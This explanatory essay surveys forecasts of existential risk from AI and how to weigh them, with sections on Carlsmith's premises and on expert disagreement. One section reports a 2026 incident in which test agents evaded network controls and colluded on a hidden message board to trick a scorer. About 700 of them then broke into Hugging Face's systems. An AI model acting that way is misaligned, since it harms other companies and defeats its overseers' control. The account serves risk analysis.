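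### What the two sides still disagreed about

Much of the project was a search for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change participants' estimates the most. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of the existential risk would rise from about 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without such a finding.

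Even so, FRI calculated that one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. So two people from opposite sides could agree on everything they had seen AI do by 2030 and still have very different forecasts for 2100.

The groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become. Both saw around a 90% chance that "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, would exist by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, not far from the concerned group's 40%.

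Skeptics who expect the danger to arrive over centuries still have plenty of reason to support safety research, unlike people who think AI is harmless. But they have less reason to accept the losses from a pause now, because waiting might bring better evidence about which precautions work.

Some of the disagreement was not specific to AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and doubted that arguments with many steps are much use for predicting it. The concerned participants were more willing to trust such arguments. Their starting precedent was that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

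One reader of FRI's summary suggested that the concerned group had to rely on theory because they were predicting an unprecedented event, while the historical record favors the other side. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that if a complicated argument can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. This reader added that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, because their work is enormously important if they're right. The reply has some force, but FRI picked these superforecasters because they were skeptical, so the fact that they weren't persuaded is weaker evidence than if they had been chosen at random.

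### How good the forecasts turned out to be

By September 2025, FRI could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. They included four measures of AI's abilities: three tests of language models, covering competition mathematics (MATH), knowledge of many subjects (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened:

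| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on Hypermind underestimated AI's test scores by the widest margins. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

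The experts' better results on AI don't establish that AI experts also deserve more trust about extinction, since the tournament's experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice the superforecasters'. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

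Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. FRI points out that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving trends, which suit such rules.

Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts for 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual) and too high on a test of fixing software (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). But these forecasters were predicting only about a year ahead, while the 2022 participants had to predict further ahead.

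### Whether a good record carries over to extinction

In FRI's tournament, the correlations between accuracy on short-run questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. So the tournament doesn't support the argument it was meant to test, that superforecasters predict better and their 0.38% is therefore the better estimate. It also doesn't support the argument that experts are right about extinction because they were less wrong about AI test scores.

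In an earlier result, participants who were best at guessing other people's forecasts also gave lower probabilities of extinction. Among the top fifth, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though only five AI experts were in that group. This is weaker support for the lower estimates than it first seemed, because the superforecasters did better mostly by being good at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

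Superforecasters' skill may not carry over to extinction risk, partly because they earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions about the near future. For those questions, they could find similar past cases and learn from their mistakes once the outcomes were known. Nobody gets this kind of practice with human extinction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the true risks might be higher or lower than either group's numbers.

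Survival won't settle the matter either. Imagine a person in 2022 who trusts the two groups' forecasts equally, and suppose that humanity is still around in 2100. The superforecasters gave this outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, her trust in the superforecasters should go from 50% to

0.9962 ÷ (0.9962 + 0.97) = 50.7%

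So after nearly eighty years without a catastrophe, she would have learned almost nothing about which group had the better estimate.

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress do matter in another way, because their risk estimates depended partly on how fast they expected AI to advance. During the tournament, the 78 superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. In the survey, they put it at 1%, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor, or something equally transformative) would exist by 2070. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. A superforecaster who now expects faster progress should probably be several times more worried than in 2022, but could still be much less worried than the experts.

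### The expert panel of 2026

The best source of this kind for current estimates is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

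The panel's ninth survey, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked about an AI catastrophe as the tournament had defined it. Depending on how fast AI improves, the experts' medians were as follows:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* compares a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, with a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. It describes the rapid scenario as roughly five times as risky. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve to one.

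The bottom row is therefore the relevant one for a reader who is confident that AI will soon surpass people at nearly everything. But the gap between the rows doesn't show how much a deliberate slowdown would reduce the risk, because worlds in which AI progresses slowly may differ in other ways, and a law could slow careful companies more than reckless ones. Still, both optimists and pessimists on the panel said that speed itself adds to the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

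The experts' estimates are much lower than those from 2022, when the tournament's AI experts gave 5% for 2050 and 12% for 2100. The difference more likely reflects who answered than a drop in concern, because AI was advancing faster than experts had forecast. The tournament had only about 30 AI experts and drew heavily from the effective altruism community.

The panel's superforecasters were more pessimistic about smaller disasters than experts or the public. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. They disagree about larger disasters partly because some expect smaller ones to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules long before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

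Death counts leave out political harm, which could also be permanent. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert estimates a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

Murphy and colleagues write that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But one of FRI's comparisons exaggerates the gap. When FRI launched a new set of forecasts in September 2026, it contrasted the experts' 0.3% and 2% with a 25% chance of human extinction that it attributed to Dario Amodei, though his estimate wasn't limited to extinction.

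### Forecasts by AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that gives four leading AI models the same questions and reports their median answer. At launch, the models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Their median forecasts for the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are more than twice the human experts' medians, but individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050, so the result depends a good deal on which models are included.

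The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) takes these numbers seriously because AI systems have become good forecasters. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The leading systems came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, and Cassi's searches for up-to-date information and combines several models. FRI had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done since. ForecastBench can score a forecast only once the answer is known, so an AI system's success there leaves the same doubt about its extinction forecasts as a superforecaster's record does.

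A larger study found that estimates of the danger varied much less among AI models than among AI researchers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the general question about extinction or disempowerment from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers. Each model produced a probability and a short explanation, and Kauk repeated every query five times. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models' estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The middle 90% of estimates from the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question ranged from 0% to 70%.

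The near-agreement among the models' answers is weaker evidence than it would be among 241 people who had studied the risk separately. Developers train language models on overlapping collections of text, which may include the survey question and its published results, and then train them further in similar ways. Surveys, experts, forecasters or the like appeared in 18% of the models' explanations, and such sources may have influenced others without being mentioned. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.

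Averaging many estimates improves accuracy because their separate errors partly cancel out, but shared errors remain. If *n* equally reliable estimates have errors with a correlation of *r* between any two of them, their average is only as informative as this number of independent estimates:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Nobody knows how correlated Kauk's models are. If the correlation were 0.5, all 241 would be worth about two independent estimates, and at 0.9 barely more than one. Someone who has already taken the researchers' surveys into account therefore risks counting them again by treating a chatbot's 10% estimate as new evidence.

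More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. Perhaps more capable models assess the risk more accurately, or perhaps they have learned more from the writing of people worried about AI. But newer models gave no higher estimates than older ones, which makes growing capability a less likely explanation. Kauk suggests training a model without published estimates to see whether it still gives a similar number.

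## The arguments and incidents behind the estimates, and whether the numbers can be relied on

AI has never caused human extinction, so researchers can't estimate the probability from past cases the way an insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers. Some researchers instead break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. They can also watch what today's AI systems do and judge whether it makes any of those steps more likely.

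### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known step-by-step estimate is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He starts from the common argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be careful about building anything more intelligent than themselves. He calls this suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled them. Humans can also shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

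More specifically, he worries about a version of instrumental convergence, in which an AI system with the wrong goals has a reason to take power from the people who might stop it.

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that can do three things: outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion; make and carry out plans; and understand how power over people would help those plans. The table gives his probability that each premise will be true by 2070, followed by two invented sets of answers that differ from his by 15 percentage points on the first five premises.

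| Premise | Carlsmith | 15 points lower | 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 50% | 80% |
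| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.0%** | **17.5%** |

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith can multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10% in a note that gave only the new total.

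Few people could say with confidence whether the third premise should get a probability of 25%, 40% or 55%, but differences of that size across five premises change the result by a factor of 18. When Carlsmith used his own low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

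The chain is more useful for finding where people disagree than for measuring the risk. Someone who thinks progress since 2021 has settled the first two premises can set both to 100%, which raises Carlsmith's original result to 9.9%. This is close to Hubinger's figure, but it covers permanent disempowerment by 2070 rather than extinction by 2036. The calculation also leaves the other premises unchanged, although the faster arrival of powerful AI would leave less time to prepare, which could make the third and fourth more likely.

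### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

Critics of estimates that multiply the probabilities of a chain of steps say the method pushes the answer down, because people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability and each added step lowers the total. Someone who never goes above 80% for a step can't get more than about 26% from six steps or 7% from twelve, whatever the subject.

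Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and two others. When people estimate the probability of a premise, they may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. To estimate the fifth, for example, they have to picture a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. If they picture today's world instead, their answer will probably be too low. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, so his result is a lower bound.

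*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a more basic complaint, similar to one from Nate Soares. Carlsmith lists what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but the reviewer would prefer to list what has to go right to end the danger. Suppose that safety requires three independent successes, each with an 80% chance. The chance of all three is 51%, so the chance of failure is 49%. Reluctance to give any step a high probability therefore lowers the estimated risk when the steps lead to catastrophe, as in Carlsmith's list, and raises it when they lead to safety.

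In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Carlsmith replied that failing to split a claim into separate premises can hide how many things would have to happen for it to be true. He also rewrote his argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, as he more or less admits, because he was already used to the six-premise version.

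The critics are right that 5% could be too low, but their objection gives no way to work out the correct figure. AI Impacts has collected ten arguments for existential risk, including ones about AI-designed weapons and about events moving too fast for people to control. It notes that the arguments often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence, so a reader can't simply add them up as ten separate chances of catastrophe.

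### The Hugging Face incident

Carlsmith wrote his report before anyone had seen AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attack another company without being told to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

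OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later.

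For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), published a summary under the same title. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason they gave in their written reasoning was to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

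The test may have encouraged this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating but expected the scorer to reject it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had found the answer, so the attack didn't improve their scores. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to looking for a solution.

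### Which premises the incident supports

The incident most directly supports the idea that AI systems will act outside the limits people set, without anyone telling them to, when doing so seems useful for a task. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. The agents also planned over several days, as Carlsmith's first premise requires, and hacking is one of the tasks he had in mind as conferring power. But breaking into one company's systems doesn't show that the agents outperform the best human hackers.

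*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims and adds the claim that some AI systems will have situational awareness, meaning they will know what they are and whether they are in training or in use. The agents' reasoning about the scorer is evidence for something close to this, since they knew they were taking a test and tried to work out its rules.

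Support for the third premise is weaker. OpenAI found that training had rewarded the model for increasingly complex cheating, which suggests that developers can produce this behavior by accident. But the third premise is about systems that look attractive to use, and this one ran inside the company with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the protections on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The outside investigators couldn't confirm this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, and Greenblatt says that their agreement didn't cover how well the safeguards worked.

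Suppose a reader shares Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise and judges that such an incident was twice as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule raises the 40% to 57%, and the product of all six premises' probabilities rises from 5.1% to 7.3%. The factor of two is invented, and people will disagree about it. But even an incident that changes someone's mind a good deal about one premise may change the final estimate by only a couple of percentage points.

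Nothing in the reports suggests that the agents could have defeated humanity, or that they were trying to. Carlsmith describes many things an AI system seeking power on a large scale might need, including money, computing power, factories, human labor and the ability to hide from people trying to stop it. He writes that moving from seeking power to getting and keeping it is "non-trivial". The July agents had a narrow aim and sometimes obstructed one another's work, and the companies regained control. The incident therefore provides very little evidence about the fifth premise.

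The Hugging Face breach bears on whether people would respond to warnings in time. Carlsmith gave the fourth premise only 65% partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and lead to corrections. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know about the board. After the breach, OpenAI locked away the model, delayed some training and tightened its security. This fits Carlsmith's expectation that smaller failures would lead to corrections, but the corrections came only after the agents had harmed another company.

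### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on any of these figures. Unlike almost every other forecast people encounter, they argue, existential risk estimates don't come from a "validated model or method". They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone or object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises FRI's expert panel. When they reissued the essay in October 2026, they wrote in a preface that the estimates had become no more rigorous in two years.

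They consider three ways a forecaster might convince a skeptic. The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer does. Forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

The second is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and understand the physics well enough to estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. Carlsmith's chain has the form of a calculation, but its inputs are his own judgments.

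That leaves personal judgment, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. But in the tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also give a mathematical reason why a record can't expose exaggerated fears of rare events. For example, two forecasters might both know the true probability of everything they are asked about, but one never gives an answer below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, their answers differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly. Identifying the better forecaster would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and around a trillion with another.

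Those numbers depend on the mix of questions, though. If a test had 300 questions, all about independent one-in-a-million events, the forecaster who always said 1% would expect three of the events to happen. If the 1% forecasts were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a few hundred questions would be enough to raise serious doubts about them. This would help identify people who exaggerate rare risks in general, but it wouldn't show who is right about AI.

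Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to work on it, and then they hear the same view from their colleagues. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens, so guessing high is safer. This penalty can't explain the tournament's figures for 2100, because FRI scored those by how well participants predicted one another's answers.

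Their political argument, which doesn't depend on any of this, is that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, particularly when some people bear most of the harm. Their example is restricting open AI models, which would hurt the people and companies that benefit from them. An expert's feeling that the risk is 10% is a poor justification to give someone whose business the restriction has made illegal.

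They also doubt that officials know how to read the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, astonished experts by describing herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

### What the forecasts are for

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and writer Harford (2026) focuses more on what people do with the figures than on whether they are accurate. He points out that people make predictions for conversation, attention and reputation as well as to guide decisions. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. He recalls a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes, laptops or game consoles. Even if the forecast had been exactly right, the company would still have made the wrong products.

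Even a correct p(doom) could be unhelpful, because a government that knew the risk was 10% still wouldn't know whether to worry more about rogue agents, engineered viruses or war, which call for different precautions. Harford sees more promise in forecasting smaller losses of money or life from AI, as FRI's AIRO project does, because people can check those forecasts and may learn something about larger dangers.

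Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford and author of a book on prediction, told The Irish Times that the forecasts can make the world more dangerous. Frightened people may become paralyzed, or hand power to those who promise safety but don't deserve it. She also notes that the people making decisions about AI don't bear most of the risk. Her warning about power is plausible, since AI companies are among those offering to manage the danger. But fear can also lead people to demand protection, and she gives no evidence about which effect is larger.

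Véliz writes that the estimates are "all over the place because we are clueless", yet she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. These claims are hard to combine, because if the wide range means that nobody knows, it is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' 0.38% as well as the 10% estimate.

### Deciding without a reliable number

Refusing to give a probability doesn't let a government avoid betting on one. Carlsmith observes that people's actions often express bets about the future even when they make no forecasts. Suppose a law would delay new medicines, at a cost of one million lives, but would also reduce the risk of extinction. If officials count only the 8.3 billion people now alive and care only about the number of deaths, rejecting the law implies that they expect it to cut the risk by less than

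1 million ÷ 8.3 billion = 0.012 percentage points

This reply succeeds against anyone who treats inaction as neutral, but it doesn't improve the available estimates. Officials might also reject the law for reasons that don't imply any particular number, such as believing they have no right to impose it.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety, although he doesn't know how worried he should be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) points out that if their work lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The arithmetic is right, but the 0.1 is an assumption. With a reduction of one in a million, the same calculation gives about 8,300 lives. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when the stakes are this large, even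 a tiny probability can seem to justify almost anything, so a decision can end up depending on a made-up figure.

A rough range of estimates is sometimes enough to decide on a policy. Suppose the law would remove a tenth of whatever risk exists. If it also led to one million deaths, it would be worth passing if the risk were above about 0.12%, and both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% from 2022 are higher than that. If it led to 100 million deaths, the risk would have to be above 12%. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay argued that risks of 2% and 17% call for very similar policies. That is true if the law would lead to one million deaths, because either risk would justify it, but at 100 million deaths only the 17% risk would. A rough range can therefore justify precautions that do little harm, but it doesn't settle the dispute over a long halt to AI development.

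Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They want policies that suit a range of estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. One of their readers asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. The question is fair because their test rules out any precaution whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe.

Even a reliable low estimate might not justify doing nothing. Another reader compared AI with an asteroid whose chance of causing extinction is close to zero only because people plan to deflect it and would almost certainly succeed. Similarly, some forecasters may give a low p(doom) because they expect governments to regulate AI. An official who cited their figure as a reason not to regulate would be rejecting the regulation that the figure assumes.

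Weak evidence is also a reason to doubt confident reassurances. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 means 95% confidence that none will happen, which seemed far too high to the commenter. But ignorance doesn't automatically make 50% the sensible estimate, since most detailed stories about the future turn out wrong, and Carlsmith doubts his own scenario for this reason.

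People can also reject the percentages and still take the warnings seriously. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* dismisses the figures as "bullshitting and spitballing" but accepts that developers are building systems that often act in unintended ways.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less even-handed about uncertainty. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation. They also leave out the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable rule for judging laws, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller, and AI developers also impose risks on others. A drug company has to show that its product is acceptably safe before selling it. Whether AI companies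 should carry a similar burden is a question of fairness that a better estimate of p(doom) wouldn't answer.

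## How a non-expert can judge and combine conflicting experts

A voter who hears Hubinger put the risk of extinction above 10% and Huang put it near zero can't settle the matter by checking their reasoning. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Socrates raises it in one of Plato's dialogues, when he wonders whether a man who knows no medicine could tell a real doctor from an impostor.

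### When it makes sense to defer

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig noted that he believed smoking causes lung cancer without having any of the evidence himself, and he thought this belief was rational. He argued that a person has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it, even if she couldn't understand the other person's evidence. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

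John Hardwig argued that a person who insisted on thinking for herself about everything would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs. She can raise objections, but she should let the experts judge whether those objections are sound. For example, someone who thinks people could simply unplug a dangerous AI system should find out how safety researchers answer that objection before treating it as decisive.

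Hardwig's argument has two conditions, though. The chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, and the experts must have done long, systematic research of a kind that helps to answer the question. Physicists met both in 1945, when they asked whether the first atomic test could set the atmosphere on fire. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk on AI, points out that they calculated a satisfactory margin of safety and could trust the result because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. A general who knew no physics therefore had good reason to believe them.

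Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment. His research has surely taught him a lot about how AI models misbehave, but it is much less clear whether it has made him good at estimating the chance of human extinction.

When experts disagree, Hardwig advises suspending belief or, if that is impossible, accepting that any choice between them won't have a rational basis. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), thought novices could do better, because a novice who can't judge two experts' reasons may still find signs that one has better reasons than the other. Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past records.

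### Watching the argument

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it's true, and exoteric if a novice can too. The case for AI risk has more exoteric parts than a dispute in particle physics. Only specialists can judge whether a training method rewards deception, but a historian or factory inspector may know as much as a programmer about whether companies keep using profitable machines after a serious accident.

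A novice who can't judge the experts' claims directly can still watch them debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, this is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns against relying on quick, smooth answers, because a practiced debater can give those without knowing much about the subject.

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander recently had a public exchange of this kind. Pinker argued that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience. He said any real intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point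 AI will surpass people. He said his argument needed nothing more complicated.

A reader with no technical training can see that this is a good answer to anyone who doubts that AI can become smarter than humans. On its own, it doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments. A very intelligent system might still need years of laboratory work to invent a new weapon, for example, and people might notice the work.

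A single exchange may only show which writer argued better that time. The Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate between skeptics and people concerned about AI gave both sides far more time to answer each other, but neither side clearly won. The reporter who described it in Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* had written a lot about the subject and still didn't know who was right. A novice who reads a few essays shouldn't expect to settle the question from the arguments alone.

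### Counting the experts who agree

Goldman argues against automatically siding with the majority of experts, because additional experts add evidence only if their views are at least partly independent. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, for example, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

He shows this with Bayes' rule. Suppose that a careful researcher would conclude that AI is dangerous 80% of the time if it really is dangerous, and 40% of the time if it isn't. Hearing her warning should then double a listener's odds that the danger is real. The effect of a second researcher's warning depends on how he came to agree:

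factor from second warning = P(he agrees with her, if she is right) ÷ P(he agrees with her, if she is wrong)

If he investigated separately and is as reliable as she is, this ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.4, so the odds double again. If he always repeats what she says, the ratio is 1 ÷ 1, and the odds stay the same. A follower who only sometimes agrees with her also adds nothing if he is as likely to agree when she is wrong as when she is right.

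If one expert's warning should raise a listener's estimate of the risk from 5% to about 9.5%, ten independent warnings of the same strength should raise it to 98%. If nine of the ten experts are only repeating the first, her estimate should stay at about 9.5%.

Many of the best-known warnings about AI are not independent of each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares now runs, and they wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* together. Their agreement should therefore count for less than that of two independent experts. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, points out that Yudkowsky also founded the rationalist movement, which overlaps with the community that worries most about AI. Many people in that community probably learned the arguments from the same few writers. The superforecasters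 are also a small social group, so their opinions are not fully independent either.

But Goldman allows that when one expert learns an argument from another, looks hard for mistakes and still agrees, his agreement is real evidence. People who used to disagree are good examples. Yudkowsky began as an optimist about AI, according to Singal. The economist Noah Smith has raised his estimate of the risk tenfold, as he explained to Shapira in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* However, the main disaster Smith has in mind is "much worse than COVID-19", which could still be far short of extinction. People whose fears have faded should count equally, but they may get less attention.

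Goldman concludes that a smaller group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. A novice therefore has good reason not to decide by majority, but she will rarely know enough about how hundreds of researchers formed their opinions to weight them correctly.

### Credentials and the relevant expert

Both sides of this dispute include experts with strong credentials, so a non-expert can't use credentials to choose between them. Hinton has a Nobel Prize and thinks 10% is a reasonable estimate of the risk. Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert and entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that he would put extinction by AI "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow".

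Credentials also show less than people tend to assume. Goldman treats them as a sign that established experts think someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts, but no university or professional body certifies anyone in predicting human extinction. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that journalists barely questioned Coxon and Hubinger's claims because they assumed that the people who make the technology know best. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender's concern about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which critics are heard less than insiders.

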